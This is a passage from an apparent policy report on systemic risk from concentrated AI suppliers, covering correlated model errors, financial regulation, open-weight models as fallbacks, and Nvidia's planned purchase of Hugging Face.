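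If two models each get 60% of questions right and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions. But suppose both models always get half the questions right because they are easy, and each has only a 20% chance, independently of the other, on the harder half. Each model still scores 60%, but both are now wrong on 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of questions. Joint failures double because the questions vary in difficulty, even though the models have no connection with each other.

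Jo and colleagues therefore estimated the difficulty of each question and recalculated the correlations on Helm and Hugging Face. They also allowed for wrong answers that are unusually tempting. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment complicates this because it could estimate a question's difficulty only from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the question simply looks hard. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when they analysed them alone, but the correlation among those models reappeared when they added other companies' models. They cannot tell whether the models on Helm are nearly independent or so alike that the method no longer detects the correlation.

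The reason models get the same case wrong matters to a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second model. If the case is inherently hard, another vendor won't help much, but if the models share a gap in their training, a vendor with different data might. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) mathematically separates two sources of shared error. Some errors come from chance in training, and training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Others arise because the data contain no examples of some rare group, such as qualified applicants with an unusual background. Every model trained on those data may then reject the same people, and only more data can fix the problem.

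The best direct evidence on using several vendors is a simulation by Kim and colleagues in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all use one model, they pick the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If the firms' choices were independent, only 0.3% would get none. With 20 different models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the ideal figure isn't zero. Using several models removed most of the exclusion, but it still left many more applicants without an interview than independent choices would have.

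In another of their simulations, accuracy mattered more than variety. Firms hired the strongest candidates when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though these models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random. Sharing a single model led to the worst hires of any arrangement that used AI.

### Fewer failures or smaller ones

A large supplier may fail less often than a small one, because it can afford better engineers and more spare equipment. The outage reports partly support this. Cloudflare said the November failure was the only one in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. Three hours in six years is about 0.006% of the time. Smaller incidents would raise that figure, but few companies that run their own servers could expect to match it. Amazon's customers could also keep copies of their data in another region, an option a small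 supplier may not offer.

None of these reports compares large suppliers with small ones, so the size of the large suppliers' reliability advantage is unknown. In the earlier example of ten banks, if harm grows as the square of the number of banks down, a shared supplier would have to fail about nine times less often than each of ten separate suppliers to cause no more harm on average. If harm grows only in proportion to that number, any improvement in reliability reduces it. The argument for a big supplier is therefore strong for a chatbot that people can do without for an afternoon, and much weaker for payments.

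### Financial rules

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating a supplier's failure as a problem for a whole sector. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reviews their work up to July 2026. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that about three quarters of UK financial firms used AI, and that foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, identified the small number of companies supplying models and infrastructure as a potential source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reached similar conclusions. Shelby cites no estimate from either body of the size of the risk.

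The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage the risks from their technology suppliers. These rules cover AI systems that support financial services, just as they cover other software. DORA also provides for direct oversight of critical suppliers.

British firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury may also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published their rules for these suppliers in November 2024. In July 2026 Shelby was still reporting that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated. He names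 no designated supplier under either the British or the European regime, so his review gives no evidence that any AI developer had been designated, though it doesn't rule that out for the EU.

The rules fit outages much better than shared errors. Firms usually state their limit on disruption as a number of hours, but a credit model can slowly become less accurate without ever going down. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit on wrong answers and check for it regularly, which is difficult when a supplier can change its model without notice. He also argues that a written fallback plan is worthless unless the firm keeps the people and skills to carry it out. A bank that replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, and then scraps the rules, has no fallback. If its competitors have done the same with the same supplier, none of them can see this from their own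 records, and a regulator could see it only by collecting the list of suppliers from every bank.

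## What open-weight models change

Anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch those copies off, whereas a closed model runs only where its developer allows it. Open weights may reduce concentration, because more companies can sell services built on the model. They may also reduce exposure to failure, because users have a fallback. For example, a bank that has scrapped its old rules for spotting suspicious payments could keep an open-weight model in reserve. Either benefit can occur without the other. If a thousand hospitals each run their own copy of one model, they don't depend on any single data centre, but every copy has the same flaws.

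### Effects on competition

In section 2.4 of the 2025 report, Bengio calls the effect of open weights on competition a key evidence gap. Companies that build applications should face more competition, since newcomers get a model they could not afford to train. Among model developers, open weights could increase or reduce competition. If a company gives its model away, outside programmers may build their tools around it, improve it for free and become easy to recruit. Bengio's example was Meta's Llama, which was fast becoming an industry standard at the time.

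Some developers publish the weights but restrict their use, and a start-up can't build a business on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. Bengio could only estimate the size of the benefit from open-source AI by analogy with open-source software. An investment of €1 billion in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced an estimated €65 billion to €95 billion in economic impact, and open-source AI might have a similar effect. The analogy is weak because ordinary open-source software runs on almost any computer, while a large model needs expensive chips.

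Work on the International AI Safety Report ended in December 2024, a few weeks before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first such model, o1, only that September, and R1 came close to it on many tests of mathematics and programming. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a late note that mentions R1 as a sign of falling costs but doesn't revisit the question of competition.

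With more evidence available in 2026, the OECD found that open-source development had lowered the cost of entry, put pressure on established companies' prices and reduced dependence on a few providers. It also warned that open source and common standards can tie users to one company's ecosystem and so increase the first mover's advantage. It did not estimate the size of either effect, so part of the evidence gap remains.

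Llama's history suggests that this kind of lock-in is weak for models. Llama was not among the seven open-weight models that Amazon (2026) compared in December 2026. Lock-in may last longer in the tools around a model, such as Nvidia's CUDA software, which developers keep using when they change models.

Estimates of open models' share of use range from 20% to 69% of tokens, but Mozilla puts their share of revenue at only 4%. Open models can still limit what closed developers charge, because a developer that raises its prices too far will lose customers to free weights. The heads of Microsoft and of the defence contractor Palantir have similarly argued that open models run in customers' own data centres will help control the cost of AI, thenews.pk reported. Microsoft also sells computing, so it has an interest in customers paying less for models.

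If models become cheap, suppliers of other parts of the system may keep the profits. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sketches four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much they cost to build. Chip and computing companies do well in all four, including the one where models resemble generic drugs. The scenarios don't prove anything about the actual market, but the reasoning is plausible, since publishing a model's weights makes it free to copy while users still need hardware to run it.

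### Who makes open models, and how far behind they are

Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Two recent Western entrants are Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Amazon published these scores, out of 100, alongside those of two closed models:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
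|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's own coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

The best open models have caught up on the first two tests but are far behind on the other two. No single number describes the gap, so a user has to know which test most resembles their own work.

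Amazon's own tasks are probably the best guide for a business. They come from across the company, from retail to chip design, and Amazon kept them out of Ergo's training. Amazon's knowledge of its own work may still have given Ergo an advantage, which could explain some of its lead over Kimi but not its 20-point loss to Opus 5.5. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Fable models, which are more powerful than Opus, so the gap between Ergo and the best closed model is probably larger than 20 points.

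The lag looks shorter when measured in time. Claude Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026. Within about six months, the open model Ergo had beaten Opus 4.8 on Amazon's tasks by 65.4 to 40.8.

A buyer who cares where a model comes from has few options. A European hospital that insisted on a European developer might end up with Mistral Large 4, which passed 39% of Amazon's tasks.

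### What a downloaded copy survives

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. Bengio points out that the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick (810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter). A hospital with the file and suitable computers can run the model without contacting the developer, so the hospital isn't affected if the developer has an outage, raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

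Open-weight models are harder to withdraw. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it controlled access to them. Nobody could have disabled copies of an open-weight model that a thousand hospitals were running themselves. But a government could still forbid hospitals to use the model, and because they are regulated, they would presumably obey.

A downloaded copy also never changes unless its user changes it, so no supplier can invalidate months of a hospital's testing overnight.

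How much of this protection a user gets depends on who runs the copy. The table leaves out legal bans and assumes the user has no other backup.

| What goes wrong | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model, hosted | Open-weight model, own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Stops | Continues if the host keeps it | Continues |
| The hosting company goes down | Stops | Stops until the user changes host | Continues |
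| The user's own servers break | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| The model has a dangerous flaw | Exposed until the developer fixes it | Exposed until the host updates | Exposed until the user updates |

Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a user who switches hosts can keep the same prompts and most of the same test results. Switching between two closed models means redoing much of that work. A second host is therefore a good backup against outages. It is almost useless against errors, because two copies of one model will make nearly all the same mistakes, whereas two closed models may make some different ones.

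A second host may protect less against outages than expected, because both hosts may rent computers in the same cloud region. Much of the measured use of open models is hosted, including all the use that the gateways Vercel and OpenRouter counted. Users who run their own copies usually run them on Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2026), so a security flaw in Nvidia's CUDA software could affect them as well as the customers of closed models.

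### A hospital's fallback

Suppose a hospital group uses Claude Opus 5.5, hosted by its supplier, to draft 1,000 discharge letters a day, and wants to run Ergo on its own computers as a fallback. Everything below is hypothetical except the model's size, the chips' memory and Amazon's test scores.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、オープンウェイトAIモデル「Ergo」を発表。毎秒400トークン超の推論速度が強み* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves only 28 gigabytes for the letters in progress. So the hospital would want two such servers, or it could compress the weights to half a byte each and accept some loss of accuracy. It has to buy the servers in advance, because an outage will end long before new ones arrive.

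The hospital wrote its prompts for Claude, and Ergo may follow them differently. For instance, it might put the medication list in the wrong place, so that the records system rejects the letter. Someone has to rewrite the prompts and check every connection to other software.

The hospital would have to repeat at least part of its testing whenever it changed the model or the prompts. A few hundred letters would show roughly how often Ergo writes a bad one, but detecting rare, dangerous mistakes takes many more. If a random sample of 3,000 test letters contains no dangerous mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Reading that many letters takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

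Someone must be available to repair the servers at any hour. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, though a contractor on call would cost less.

**Lost quality.** Assume that letters go wrong as often as Amazon's coding tasks, with 85% right from Opus 5.5 and 65% from Ergo. Assume also that a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a letter from scratch or to redo a bad one. Leaving aside the time for checking, the doctors' daily work is then:

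| | Bad drafts | Hours of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 150 | 37.5 |
| Ergo | 350 | 87.5 |
| No AI | none | 250 |

Switching to Ergo adds 50 hours of work a day, equivalent to about six extra doctors on eight-hour shifts. That is a heavy burden, but Ergo is still worth having as a fallback because it saves more than three quarters of the time that Opus 5.5 saves.

This holds only if the doctors catch the bad drafts. If they miss one in ten, the number of bad letters that reach patients rises from 15 a day to 35. The hospital might accept that for a day or two, but for drug doses it might do better to use no AI and have people do the calculations, provided that enough of them still know how.

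Renting Ergo by the token is cheaper. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, its service for hosted models, from $1 per million input tokens, as CoRRiENTE reported. The hospital then needs no servers or night shift, though it still has to rewrite its prompts and retest. But if it already gets Claude through Bedrock, a failure at Amazon could disable both models. Renting protects the hospital from a withdrawal by Anthropic, but only its own servers would protect it from an outage like the one in Northern Virginia.

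### Flaws that spread with the copies

Companies often adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. A hospital's letter-writing tool and an insurer's claims software may come from different vendors but derive from the same base model. If the base model has a weakness, both products may have it, and the hospital and the insurer may not know that the products are related. Bengio lists biases and vulnerability to attack among the flaws that spread this way. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture share more wrong answers, which fits this concern but doesn't show how often fine-tuning removes a particular flaw.

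Closed models can have the same flaws, but their hosts can fix them for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can neither make users install a fix nor recall the old version. Sites that host the weights can delete their copies, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Slow updating leaves old flaws in use for longer, but it also limits how many users a faulty update reaches. Suppose that each day 5% of the users who still have the old version install the new one. After 30 days, 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, still have the old flaw. But if the update is faulty and the developer notices after a day, only 5% of users have installed it. A hosted service that updates everyone at once would have exposed all of them, as Cloudflare did with its bad file. Whether slow updating is safer overall depends on whether old flaws or bad updates do more damage, and there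 seems to be no good data on that for AI models.

Open weights also let many more researchers look for flaws, which helps developers fix them in later versions. But attackers can look for flaws too, and Bengio notes that the weaknesses they find in an open model sometimes also exist in closed ones. A hospital with a closed main model and an open fallback could therefore lose both to one attack, even though the models come from different companies and run in different buildings.

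### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Many users get their open models from the same website, Hugging Face. It hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to Nvidia, and over 200,000 companies use it. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* calls it the single hub for open weights and notes that its address is the default in the software library that developers use to download models.

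If Hugging Face went down, models that were already running would keep running. A company that downloads the weights each time it starts a new server couldn't bring new servers into use, much like Amazon's customers who couldn't start new servers during the 2025 outage. A company can easily avoid this by storing the file itself. A tampered file would be worse than an outage, because it could reach many organisations before anyone noticed. Hugging Face has already had at least one break-in, according to a passing mention in thenews.pk.

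On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase would give the company that dominates AI chips control of the main site where people find models to run on them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes it as part of a push into the software and tools around AI. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500, so it would own the platform on which its models compete with everyone else's.

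Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder, cloud and make of chip, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. noze notes that the promise appears in a blog post, which is a weak guarantee for a purchase of this size. Nvidia could also keep the promise and still steer users toward its own chips, by making them the default or ensuring that new models work on them first.

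The US Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). These questions add to an investigation into Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden.

Ten civil-society organisations have also asked European competition authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that they object because Europe might escape its dependence on a few models only to become more dependent on one company's chips. An EU review isn't automatic, because it normally requires at least two of the merging companies to have more than €250 million each in EU turnover, and Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026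 on Nvidia's challenge to the review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face matters more for concentration than for exposure to failure. Hugging Face is already a common dependency, and a new owner doesn't increase that dependence. Nvidia's engineers might make the site more reliable. But the deal would change who sets the rules for developers of rival chips and models, and a regulator could limit that change by making the promise of neutrality a binding condition. As of 4 December 2026 no regulator had done so, and the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).
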